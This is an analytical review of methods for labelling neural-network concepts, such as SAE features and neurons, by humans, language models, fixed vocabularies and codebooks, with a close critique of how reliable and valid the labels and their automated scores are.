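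The figure of 155 comes from a rough calculation. Suppose the panels' majority votes match for 50% of concepts. Suppose also that the topic model produces a match the votes lacked for 30% of concepts and loses a match the votes had for 15%, so its labels match for 65%. A study of about 155 concepts would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A second version could test topic models as an aid to labellers. One group would see only the examples, and another would also see a topic's word list based on captions of many more examples. A third group would see the examples with a word list from a different concept. If the third group's labels also moved towards the words on their list, the lists would be anchoring people as well as informing them.

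The topic model would pass if it made the panels agree more than majority voting did and its labels predicted activity at least as well. If agreement rose but the labels predicted activity less well, the topic model would probably be favouring vaguer words or shared mistakes. If majority voting did equally well, the researchers would have little reason to use anything more complicated. They should also ask several people to name the same topics. If those people disagreed as often as the original labellers had, the topic model would only have moved the subjectivity to the naming step.

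## Labels written by language models

When people can't agree on what to call a concept, a language model can write the label instead, based on examples that activate the concept. A second model can then check how well the label predicts the concept's activity. Researchers call this autointerpretability. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for single neurons, and others later adapted it to SAE features.

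The main reason to have language models write the labels is that labelling 65,536 features by hand is impractical. Using one model with one prompt also seems to end the disagreement between labellers, because every label comes from the same source. This is an improvement only if the labels are good, which researchers mostly judge by automated scores.

### From examples to a score

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, used a fairly standard version of the procedure to evaluate a new way of training SAEs. One of their published examples is a feature that responds to round things. Labelling and scoring it took three steps:

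1. Select the activating examples. The researchers ran text through the model and kept 15 passages that activated the feature, with the active words marked. They included a "round" bowl, "circular" craters and a "cylindrical" tube.
2. Prompt the explainer. This is the language model that acts as labeller. The prompt asked for one sentence of up to 30 words that was neither too specific nor too broad, and the resulting label was about words for round or circular shapes.
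3. Score the label on held-out text. Another language model, the scorer, saw the label and 15 new passages, without the feature's activity. It listed the passages on which it expected the feature to be active, and the researchers compared its list with the real activity.

One of the new passages mentioned a circular bezel. Another used "round" in a different sense, to refer to the eleventh round of a competition.

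Jin and colleagues scored each label by the share of correct predictions. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four other scores:

- Simulation. The scorer predicts how active the concept will be, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A perfect label gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.
- Detection. The scorer says which texts activate the concept. With yes-or-no answers, the score is the average of two shares, the active texts it accepts and the inactive texts it rejects. If it accepts 4 of 10 active texts and rejects 9 of 10 inactive ones, the score is 0.65. Guessing gets 0.5.
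- Fuzzing. The scorer sees texts with some words marked and says whether the marked words are the ones that fit the label. Guessing again gets 0.5.
- Purity. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label. The researchers then rank the texts by the concept's real activity and check whether those that fit the label come first. If the first, second and fourth of five texts fit, the precision at those points is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the score is their average, 0.92.

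### Changing one part at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues wanted to know how far these scores depend on arbitrary choices in the procedure. They tested SAEs on two language models, Pythia 160M and the much larger Apertus 8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing at a time:

- The corpus (the collection of texts). They used the Pile, which resembles the SAEs' training data, as well as C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
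- The random draw of examples. They drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and did this five times.
- The explainer. They compared two small commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording. They had Gemini Flash paraphrase each label three times without changing its meaning.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the ICC first for Pythia and then for Apertus. The ICC is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between features.

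| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores were fairly stable when only the wording changed, and moderately stable with a different explainer. They were close to useless for comparing individual features when the texts changed. Of the ten Pythia features with the highest simulation scores on one draw of texts, on average fewer than one would be in the top ten on the next draw. About seven would stay in the top ten after a paraphrase.

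The high agreement between paraphrases may be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored them. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICC was still about 0.8 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, possibly because its scores reflected little real difference between features. Its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Detection has a milder version of the same problem. With ten active and ten inactive texts, its score can only change in steps of 0.05. Across draws on Pythia, the features' scores had a standard deviation of about one step.

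Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. The draw was the largest source of variance in simulation scores on Pythia, at 59% according to the paper's text and 50% according to its table of results. In the table, the draw was also the largest source for purity (63% on Pythia and 62% on Apertus), while the corpus contributed most to detection (60% and 46%). The architecture, meaning which of three types of SAE the features came from, contributed 15% for detection on Apertus and 3% or less in every other case.

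These percentages show how the five sources compare, but probably not how much of the total variation each one explains. They add up to about 100% for each score, which leaves no share for differences between the features.

Still, the result is a problem for anyone who uses these scores to decide which SAE is best. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 between architectures, but from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws with the same SAE, corpus and explainer.

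That last range is surprisingly wide, because each average covers a couple of hundred features and differences between independent random draws should nearly cancel out. The five draws also ranked in the same order on both models, which would happen by chance once in 120 times, and purity showed the same effect. This may be because each draw used the same random seed for every feature, so it picked the same positions from each feature's ranked list of 100 texts.

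If so, part of the problem is easy to fix by using the same draw for every architecture. The scores of individual features would still be unreliable. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the common shift would raise the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia, and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus.

### The same words, different scores

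A researcher can't detect this instability by reading the labels. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws had the same published label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores on those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The labels from the other two draws were nearly the same, and one of them scored −0.18.

When identical labels get different scores, the difference probably comes from the texts used to score them, as van der Ben and colleagues argue. Correlations based on a few texts vary a lot. If the true correlation is 0.5, a sample of ten texts will give a value between about −0.2 and 0.86 in 95% of cases. With 100 texts, the range narrows to between 0.34 and 0.63.

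Van der Ben and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers can't use the similarity of labels as a quick check on the stability of scores. The algebra feature supports this conclusion, but the average similarities are harder to interpret. Labels from the two explainers had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 on Apertus. Paraphrases averaged 0.95, while the labels another Apertus feature received from different corpora averaged 0.81, even though they described titles and headings, passive constructions and assembly code. The two explainers may therefore have often written noticeably different labels for the same feature.

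### When disagreement between corpora is real

A low ICC across corpora may reflect real differences between the corpora rather than a faulty score. A feature that responds to programming comments may have a clear meaning on GitHub and hardly any on Wikipedia, so its score should differ between the two.

The labels can differ for the same reason. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote labels about bacteria and diseases from texts in the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and a label about computer viruses from the code. The simulation scores were all fairly high, from 0.69 to 0.88. Each label may be right about the texts it was based on, as with BERT's neuron 221.

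The explainer's labels for another feature are harder to defend. It described the feature as product descriptions or technical processes on the Pile, and as disclosures, revelations or directives on Wikipedia. The simulation score fell from 0.81 on the Pile to 0.44 on Wikipedia. The feature could have a second meaning on Wikipedia, or the explainer may have found a theme in ten loosely related sentences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with random directions.

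Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't fully explain the instability, because scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text. But the Pile also contains academic writing and dialogue, so the two collections differ more than they assume. The five draws are better evidence of noise, because they all used the same corpus.

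The corpus also affects which features get a score. In Pythia, 258 features had at least one activating example in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia.

### Reliable scores can still be wrong

Van der Ben and colleagues studied reliability, which is whether a score stays the same when irrelevant details change. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case how well a label describes a feature. A scorer that measured only how well labels were written could be perfectly reliable without being valid. Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels for features of an untrained network could still score well, which is some reason to worry about validity.

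An unreliable score can still be useful if researchers average enough draws. By the Spearman-Brown formula, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 39 on Apertus to reach an ICC of 0.75. That would be a lot of scoring for every feature in an SAE, but manageable for the few dozen features that a study relies on.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a less demanding check, which is to repeat the scoring on several draws and be cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. They also recommend reporting the corpus, how the examples were selected, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Papers that leave these out are hard to compare.

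The experiments covered one layer of each network and used the same scorer throughout. Both explainers were much weaker than the best models available, so stronger ones might agree more closely. A better explainer wouldn't help with the draws, though, if the noise comes from the test texts.

### Asking for the main theme

A simpler approach is to ask a language model for the main theme of the examples and how many of them it covers. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Prototype Transformer* to study a new kind of language model. Instead of the usual attention mechanism, each layer of the new model has 32 trained vectors, called prototypes, which control how information passes along a text. The researchers hoped that each prototype would come to represent a concept people could name.

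For each prototype, they collected the ten texts that activated it most strongly, along with the most active words in each. They gave these to GPT-5.1, which returned:

- the main recurring theme
- a score from 1 to 10 for how separate this theme was from any others
- a score from 1 to 10 for coverage, meaning how many of the texts contained the theme
- the number of unrelated themes, up to 10
- a written explanation

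They did the same for a standard model of similar size, using its attention heads and the features of an SAE. The table gives the averages, and the SAE average is from the better-scoring of two selections of features.

| Source of the concepts | Separation | Coverage | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| SAE features | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
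| Null baseline | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

This prompt produces a main theme and its share of the texts, much as a topic model does, plus a warning when a concept seems polysemantic. A reader learns much more from "school stories, 6 of 10 texts, 3 themes" than from "school stories" alone.

GPT-5.1 found a theme in about four out of ten texts even in the null baseline, so a coverage of 4 is no evidence of a meaningful concept. Much of the evidence that labellers find themes in almost anything comes from human labellers, but GPT-5.1 seems to have the same tendency.

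The answers are also slightly inconsistent. If the main theme covers an average of 7.88 texts and each remaining text has one theme of its own, there can be at most 3.12 themes on average, but GPT-5.1 reported 3.86. Some texts may contain several themes, or the model may have estimated each number separately instead of counting.

To measure coverage, the model picks a theme from ten texts and then reports how many of the same ten contain it. Unlike detection, this doesn't involve a prediction. Coverage is close to a measure of recall, so it favours broad themes.

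Yordanov and colleagues also tested a few labels by disrupting the prototypes they describe. Disrupting a prototype that seemed to represent "female" reduced the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, while disrupting one that seemed to represent "male" increased it by up to 17%. These effects support the labels with evidence from the network's behaviour, which GPT-5.1's scores can't provide. The researchers still advise treating the labels as approximations.

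### Several labels for one feature

Counting a feature's themes can show that it needs more than one label, but it doesn't produce those labels. PRISM, a method that Laura Kopf and colleagues published in 2025, can produce several labels for a feature. It groups the feature's activating texts by their embeddings and has a language model describe each group separately.

Two labels would suit the feature that responded to diseases and to computer viruses. Suppose that 60 of its activating texts are about diseases and 40 are about malicious software. The label "diseases" would have a recall of 0.60. Adding the label "malicious software" would raise the recall to 1.00, and readers would also learn that the feature responds to this surprising combination of subjects.

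More labels aren't always better, however. Adding a label can never reduce recall, so a method that gave every feature ten labels would look excellent if judged on recall alone. Researchers must therefore consider precision as well. They must also decide how finely to divide the texts. "Diseases" and "computer viruses" could be two concepts that share a feature, or a single concept of infection in both bodies and computers. As with topic models, a clustering algorithm will produce one group or two depending on its settings.

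### An agent that tests its own labels

The labels discussed so far describe what activates a feature. Liu and colleagues built an agent that also describes a feature's effects. It runs experiments on the feature and revises any description that fails.

To test the description of the inputs, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't. The agent runs both sets through the network. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't. Both shares must reach 0.8 for the description to pass. If 9 of 10 matching prompts activate the feature but 3 of 10 near misses do too, the shares are 0.9 and 0.7. The score is 0.79, and the description fails because it's too broad.

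To test the description of the outputs, the agent changes the feature's strength and records which words become more or less likely. The output score is the share of the total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for words that fit the description but became less likely. A description passes if it scores at least 0.5. Suppose strengthening the cat feature raises "cute" by 3 units, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated word by 1. "Affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 units and scores 0.83. A broader description that also fitted "fierce", which fell by 1.5 units, would score 0.58.

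A language model then rates the connection between the two descriptions from 1 to 5, with 4 as a pass. If any part fails, the agent can revise it, try different prompts or change the strength of the intervention. It has up to ten rounds.

On 100 features, the agent's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method called Token Change. The gap in output scores is partly due to the design, because the agent uses that score to revise its descriptions and Token Change doesn't.

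The near misses are probably the most important part for labelling, because they directly penalise vague labels that would often pass a test on random text. The result also depends on how the network responds. Even if the same language model wrote both the label and the test prompts, it can't make the feature respond to them.

Rating the connection is more subjective. A second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged the same descriptions from the same evidence without seeing the first model's scores. The two models agreed on whether the connection passed 80.4% of the time and on whether the output description passed 87.1% of the time. People with experience of SAEs mostly agreed with the connection ratings.

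### Do people and GPT-5-mini pick the same texts?

Jin and colleagues tested how closely a language model's results match people's. Three annotators with high-school-level English labelled 30 features from the same activating examples the explainer saw. For each feature, they then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini, the scorer in the study, did the same prediction task using the explainer's labels.

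| Compared with GPT-5-mini | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation of scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Most features are inactive on most texts, so two labellers could often match just by answering "inactive". How much this inflates the 97.3% depends on how many of the 15 texts the feature was active on. In the published example about round things, roughly five texts fit the label. If features were active on a third of all texts and both sides marked about that many, chance agreement would be 56% and Cohen's kappa would be 0.94. If they were active on only one text in 15, chance agreement would be 88% and kappa would be 0.78, which is still a lot of agreement beyond chance.

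The results also limit how much the annotators could have disagreed with each other. Based on the percentages, they differed from GPT-5-mini on 10, 15 and 11 predictions. If they all judged the same texts, any two of them differed on at most 26 out of 450, so they agreed at least 94% of the time. People usually write the same label much less often than that, yet these annotators agreed this much even though they chose their own words. Many differences in wording may therefore have had little effect on which texts people expected to be active.

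The test was easy, though, like an intrusion test with obvious intruders. Most of the published texts about other subjects have nothing to do with shapes, so "round objects" and "geometric shapes" would have produced nearly the same predictions. The 97.3% is good evidence that people and the model saw roughly the same pattern, but weak evidence that they agreed on its boundaries.

The correlation of 0.74 measures whether features that scored well with people also scored well with GPT-5-mini. It can be much lower than the match rate because the scores were probably close together. SAEs like these scored about 0.92 on average, or about 14 correct predictions out of 15, so one different answer could noticeably change a feature's rank. The three correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 30 features.

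### One labeller instead of many

Replacing a group of people with one language model removes the differences between labellers, but so would having one person write all the labels. The single labeller still has habits, and without anyone else's labels to compare, those habits are hard to see.

Some of these habits come from the prompt. Jin and colleagues told their explainer to avoid being too specific or too broad, keep to 30 words and follow the style of four sample labels. These instructions decide matters that people often disagree on, such as how general a label should be. The annotators received nearly the same instructions, which may be one reason their predictions matched the model's so well. Length limits in the prompt can also affect scores. When van der Ben and colleagues restricted both explainers to ten words, simulation and detection scores fell on Apertus but hardly changed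 on Pythia.

Other habits come from the model. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini had similar average scores in the same study but differed on which features were easiest to interpret. A laboratory that used only one of them would miss this difference. Liu and colleagues' agent can also accumulate habits, because it saves successful revisions as reusable "skills" for later features. These skills raised the share of new features that passed all three tests from 58% to 92%. They should also make the labels more uniform, including in ways the tests don't measure.

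It is easier to study how a language model labels concepts than how a person does, because researchers can publish the prompt, rerun it with another model and compare thousands of labels. This works best with models that anyone can download, since a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. Jin and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-5-mini as a limit on reproducibility.

Current evidence suggests that automated labelling mostly applies one labeller's habits to every feature. That may be acceptable when labelling a whole SAE, because consistent labels make searching easier and most features will never matter to anyone. For the few features that support a conclusion, it would be better to use explainers from two different developers and look for texts on which their labels predict different activations. If one explainer wrote "diseases" and the other wrote "infections, including computer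 viruses", checking whether the feature activates on a handful of texts about malicious software would show which label fits.

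## Fixed vocabularies, codebooks and label audits

Labellers have less room to disagree if they all choose from the same list of words, and a short list also limits how specific a label can be. Another approach is to let people or language models write their own labels, then check them against written rules and further evidence. Checking takes extra time for every concept, but a list may not contain the right word.

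### The nearest of 20,000 words

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, took people out of the naming step altogether. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which gives a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" similar embeddings. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's image embeddings. Each feature is a direction in the same space as the words, so software can compare the two directly:

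label of feature c = the word v with the highest cos(p_c, T(v))

Here p_c is the feature's direction, T(v) is CLIP's embedding of the word, and cos is cosine similarity. The candidates were the 20,000 most frequent English words. Anyone with the same SAE, word list and version of CLIP will get the same labels.

Every feature gets the nearest word in the vocabulary as its label, even if no word fits. A practice example from the researchers' user study paired the word "specified" with images that had no clear common theme.

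In the study, 22 people rated 15 SAE features and nine of CLIP's own neurons, which an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, had labelled from the same list. For each one, participants saw 12 strongly activating images and rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, whether the word described it. The SAE features generally scored higher on both questions. Features whose direction was closer to their word also had more consistent images, so a low similarity between the two is a sign that the label may be meaningless.

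Like many earlier studies, this one asked people to endorse a proposed label. But the practice examples showed participants that some words deserved a low rating, which should have made them less likely to approve everything. The sample of features was small, and the researchers recruited participants internally.

Another experiment tested whether the labels were useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using only photographs of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The classifier relied on ten concepts. The researchers used only the labels to decide which to keep. They kept the five that seemed to be about birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks") and removed the rest, including "forest", "beach" and the unclear "clic". Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. At least for these concepts, the labels were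 good enough to find most of what was misleading the classifier.

### When the right word is missing

Two features in *Discover-then-Name* shared a label for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got its own label. When they removed "bridge" instead, the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and a well-known suspension bridge respectively.

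A reader who saw the label "prague" would probably think the model recognised a city. Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the method would return "prague" every time. Leaving a feature unlabelled when its similarity to the nearest word falls below a threshold would partly solve this. People who choose from a list need a similar option, such as "none of these".

Adding words to the list also helps, but people then agree less on which to choose. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024), 12 hired annotators labelled English texts by subject, with three people labelling each text. They chose one of ten broad topics, such as science, and one of 100 narrower ones, such as astronomy, from the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa.

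| Text shown | 10 topics | 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Five sentences | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The narrow topic had to belong to the broad one, so people who disagreed about the broad topic would also disagree about the narrow one. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the drop isn't just because random matches are rarer on a longer list.

With 100 topics, annotators agreed slightly less when they saw more text. Barrett and colleagues explain that annotators often marked single sentences as having no topic, which accounted for much of their agreement. With five sentences, they more often chose a real topic, and their choices varied more. The researchers wanted to measure people's intuitions, so they gave little guidance on difficult cases. Training would probably have raised all four figures.

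A very short list has the opposite problem. If the only choices were "vehicle", "animal" and "building", nearly everyone would choose "vehicle" for a concept that responds to wheels, even though that label scored much worse than "wheel" in the earlier example.

### Two million possible labels

Software can search a list far too long for people to use. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, chose labels from a hierarchy of about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. They studied 64 neurons near the end of an image classifier that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. Their method is called concept induction, and it works as follows:

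1. Run 1,370 images through the classifier.
2. For each neuron, collect the positive examples, which activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples, which reach at most 20%.
3. Look up the objects that people have already marked in each image, and match them to categories in the hierarchy.
4. Use logical rules to search for a category, or a combination of categories, that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.
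5. Keep the label with the highest coverage.

Coverage is the share of examples that the label puts on the correct side:

coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that don't fit) / all examples

A critic can trace each label back to the images and rules that produced it, which they can't do with labels from a language model. But small differences can decide which label is chosen. Neuron 1 was labelled "cross walk", which had a coverage of 0.994, while a label about bushes had 0.993.

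Dalal and colleagues then tested the labels on new images. They searched Google Images for each label and counted it as confirmed if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron. They also measured how often images found with the other labels activated the neuron. The table shows five examples.

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Matching images that activated it | Other images that activated it |
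|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Shower stall and screen door | 0.999 | 98.5% | 31.7% |
| 1 | Cross walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 0 | Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| 20 | Fire hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| 60 | Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Coverage was at least 0.96 for every label, but the new images confirmed the labels of only 20 of the 50 neurons that were ever active. When few images activate a neuron strongly, coverage, like accuracy, can be high even for a label that fits nothing.

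The confirmation test also has a weakness, because it accepted "building" for a neuron that responded to 72% of the other images as well. In a second test on further images, the neuron was not significantly more active for buildings than for everything else. "Building" was the only one of the 20 confirmed labels to fail this second test.

Dalal and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect as sources of labels. GPT-4, given the same object lists, produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, and CLIP-Dissect for eight. GPT-4's labels were often broader than those from concept induction. For example, it used "Street Scene" for four neurons that concept induction had labelled "cross walk", "skyscraper", "fire escape" and "road, car".

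A broader label isn't necessarily wrong here, since the classifier was built to recognise scenes. For neuron 1, the two labels did about equally well. "Street Scene" images activated it 92.1% of the time and other images 29.9%. But crossings appear in street scenes, so we can't tell from these figures which label is better. Street photographs without a crossing would be a fairer test. People found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from the hierarchy, though they liked labels written by people best.

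### How to read an error margin

An image is a false alarm if it activates a neuron but doesn't fit the neuron's label. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), an earlier paper that Dalal and colleagues build on, proposes publishing the false-alarm rate with each label. For example, the neuron labelled "buffet" reached 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet.

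This is useful, but the paper misinterprets it. It concludes that when the neuron is this active, "buffet" will be wrong in at most about 12% of cases. But the error rate depends on how common buffets are. If 10 out of 1,000 images show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron, about 123 of the other 990 would activate it too, so "buffet" would be wrong for about 92% of the images that activate it.

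False-alarm rates also varied between image collections. On a second set of 1,050 images, for which crowd workers had filled in missing labels, the rate for "buffet" rose to 25.8%. The rate for "cross walk" rose from 6.8% to 16.4%, while the rate for "central reservation" fell from 58.0% to 34.3%. The paper reports that rates were lower overall on the second set, but this final test included only labels that had already shown a significant drop, so an overall drop was almost certain.

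Combining neurons was more successful. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", responded to 99% of skyscraper images but also to 55% of other images. Neuron 22 and two other skyscraper neurons all responded to 95% of skyscraper images and 29% of other images. Some labels may therefore fit a group of neurons better than any single one.

### Labels with a grammar

A structured language restricts how labellers can combine words as well as which words they use. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one for SAE features after looking through thousands of examples. The name refers to regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. It has three basic elements:

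- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact text "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches variants such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue".

Labellers can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or limit it to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.". A colour element limited to political contexts would match "Green Party" but not "green apple".

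In free text, the label "color" could mean the word, its variants or colours in general. The structured language makes the labeller choose one of these, which should reduce disagreement about how general a label is.

To test the language, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 in free text and in semantic regexes. The table compares the regexes with the better of two free-text methods. Clarity measures whether texts written to fit a description activate the feature. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. The other scores are of the same kinds used for free-text labels written by language models.

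| Score | GPT-2, free text | GPT-2, regex | Gemma 2, free text | Gemma 2, regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Boggust and colleagues describe the regexes as on par with free text, which seems generous. Across three SAEs and six scores, the regexes had a lower average than one free-text method in 17 of 18 comparisons, though they did better against the other. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the regexes, because GPT-4o-mini was given 20 examples per feature when writing free text but only ten when writing regexes. It also had to rely on a short description of the new language, both to write the labels and to score them.

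The regexes were more consistent than the free-text descriptions. The researchers described each of a small set of GPT-2 features five times, using a different random sample of activating examples each time. The regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two free-text methods.

Exact match is a strict test for free text. The method that scored 0.0% produced descriptions with a median length of 139 characters, compared with 41 for the regexes, so there was much more room for the wording to vary. The figures therefore don't show how often the free-text labels for a feature differed in meaning.

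Even in the restricted language, about two thirds of the comparisons didn't match. Some of the differences may be trivial, because a feature can have several valid regexes. For instance, the rules don't specify whether "fruit" also covers "Fruit", so GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed both.

### Can people use the structured labels?

Boggust and colleagues also gave labels for 12 features to 24 AI experts at their organisation. Each participant saw three free-text labels and three regex labels, all for different features. For each label, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

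This is a much better test than asking whether a label looks right, because participants had to use the label to predict the feature's behaviour. They did at least as well with regexes on 9 of the 12 features.

Extra words in the free-text labels sometimes misled people. One feature responded to "expected to", but its label also said that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. So a participant wrote a near miss that contained "expected to" without predicting anything, and it strongly activated the feature. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who saw the regex included "p.m.", but someone who saw the free-text label wrote about the evening and left it out.

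Short labels can also leave out too much. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences. Many people who saw the label `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The free-text label mentioned specific events, so people wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

The researchers chose features for which both labels were already fairly accurate, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with a bad regex, which could look more precise than it is. The language can describe a polysemantic feature by joining two unrelated meanings as alternatives, but for more tangled features the result can be a long list that nobody can interpret.

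### Stable names and stable content

Fixed names can make an explanation look more consistent without making it more accurate. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) studied both properties in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, but in language models' explanations of their own decisions rather than in extracted concepts.

In one task, a model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated how risky a prompt was. In both, it then listed the three factors that had most influenced its decision. The researchers first compared 13 ways of asking for this list. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words, and one made it choose from fixed names. These were the 18 fields of the client's profile in the first task and eight categories of risk in the second.

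Fixed names made the lists much more stable when the researchers repeated the question. Their measure of instability fell from 0.929 to 0.235 for the advisors and from 0.858 to 0.240 for the prompts. Some of this improvement may come only from more consistent wording. If a model wrote "wealth" once and "net worth" the next time, its free-text answers could look different even if the two terms meant the same thing. The second task also offered little choice, since each prompt contained only three or four kinds of risk.

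Pawar and colleagues then checked whether the listed factors influenced the decisions. They tested what they call necessity by changing one factor at a time and checking whether the decision changed. They tested sufficiency by keeping one factor, hiding or removing the others, and checking whether the decision stayed the same. The table gives averages for eight models or settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

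| Result | Advisors, necessity | Advisors, sufficiency | Prompts, necessity | Prompts, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's ranking and measured influence | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Answers that left out a factor more influential than one they listed | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The lists contained some useful information but often missed an important factor. The figures for advisors may be too pessimistic, because the researchers compared the best of 15 unlisted factors with the worst of three listed ones. Each score came from only three trials, so an unlisted factor could sometimes score better by luck.

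The researchers say that stable names aren't evidence of accurate explanations. But the fixed names made accuracy easier to test, because each one referred to a specific part of the input that they could change. A fixed vocabulary for concepts could have the same advantage if every label came with a set of test inputs. Otherwise, people could all agree on the label "prague" without anyone checking whether the feature responds to bridges outside Prague.

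### Writing a codebook

A codebook is a list of labels with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. The label "wheel" might include tyres and steering wheels but exclude plates and clocks, and labellers would use "round object" if the concept also responds to plates or clocks. The people who write the codebook still make subjective choices, but they make them once, in a document that others can criticise.

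Written criteria can produce high agreement on simple decisions. In *Educational Short Videos*, a literature review by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), two reviewers independently decided which of 4,384 publications to include. They agreed on 91.4%, with a kappa of 0.83, and settled the other 376 by discussion. Choosing a label leaves far more room for disagreement than these yes-or-no decisions.

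The same study used a more elaborate procedure to label topics from the 2,169 publications it included:

1. Fit the topic model and fix its 16 topics before naming any of them.
2. Collect each topic's 12 highest-weighted terms and the titles of its eight most typical publications.
3. Give this evidence separately to two language models, which propose labels.
4. Compare the 16 provisional labels with each other and reword any that overlap.
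5. Have two researchers independently check each label against the evidence and the labels of similar topics.
6. Settle any differences by discussion.

Fixing the topics before labelling them prevents disagreements about labels from changing the results. The largest topic stays the largest whatever people call it. By contrast, when Nguyen and colleagues labelled clusters of moral dilemmas, they merged any that had the same name, so their choice of labels affected the topics. The disadvantage of fixing topics first is that a muddled topic must keep a single label even if it would be better to split it.

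Comparing neighbouring labels is especially useful for SAE features, which can be very similar. It would show, for example, that two features were both called "bridge". But it doesn't catch every vague label. Zhang and colleagues called their largest topic "Skill Development in Educational Contexts", but "in Educational Contexts" adds little when every publication in the collection is about educational videos.

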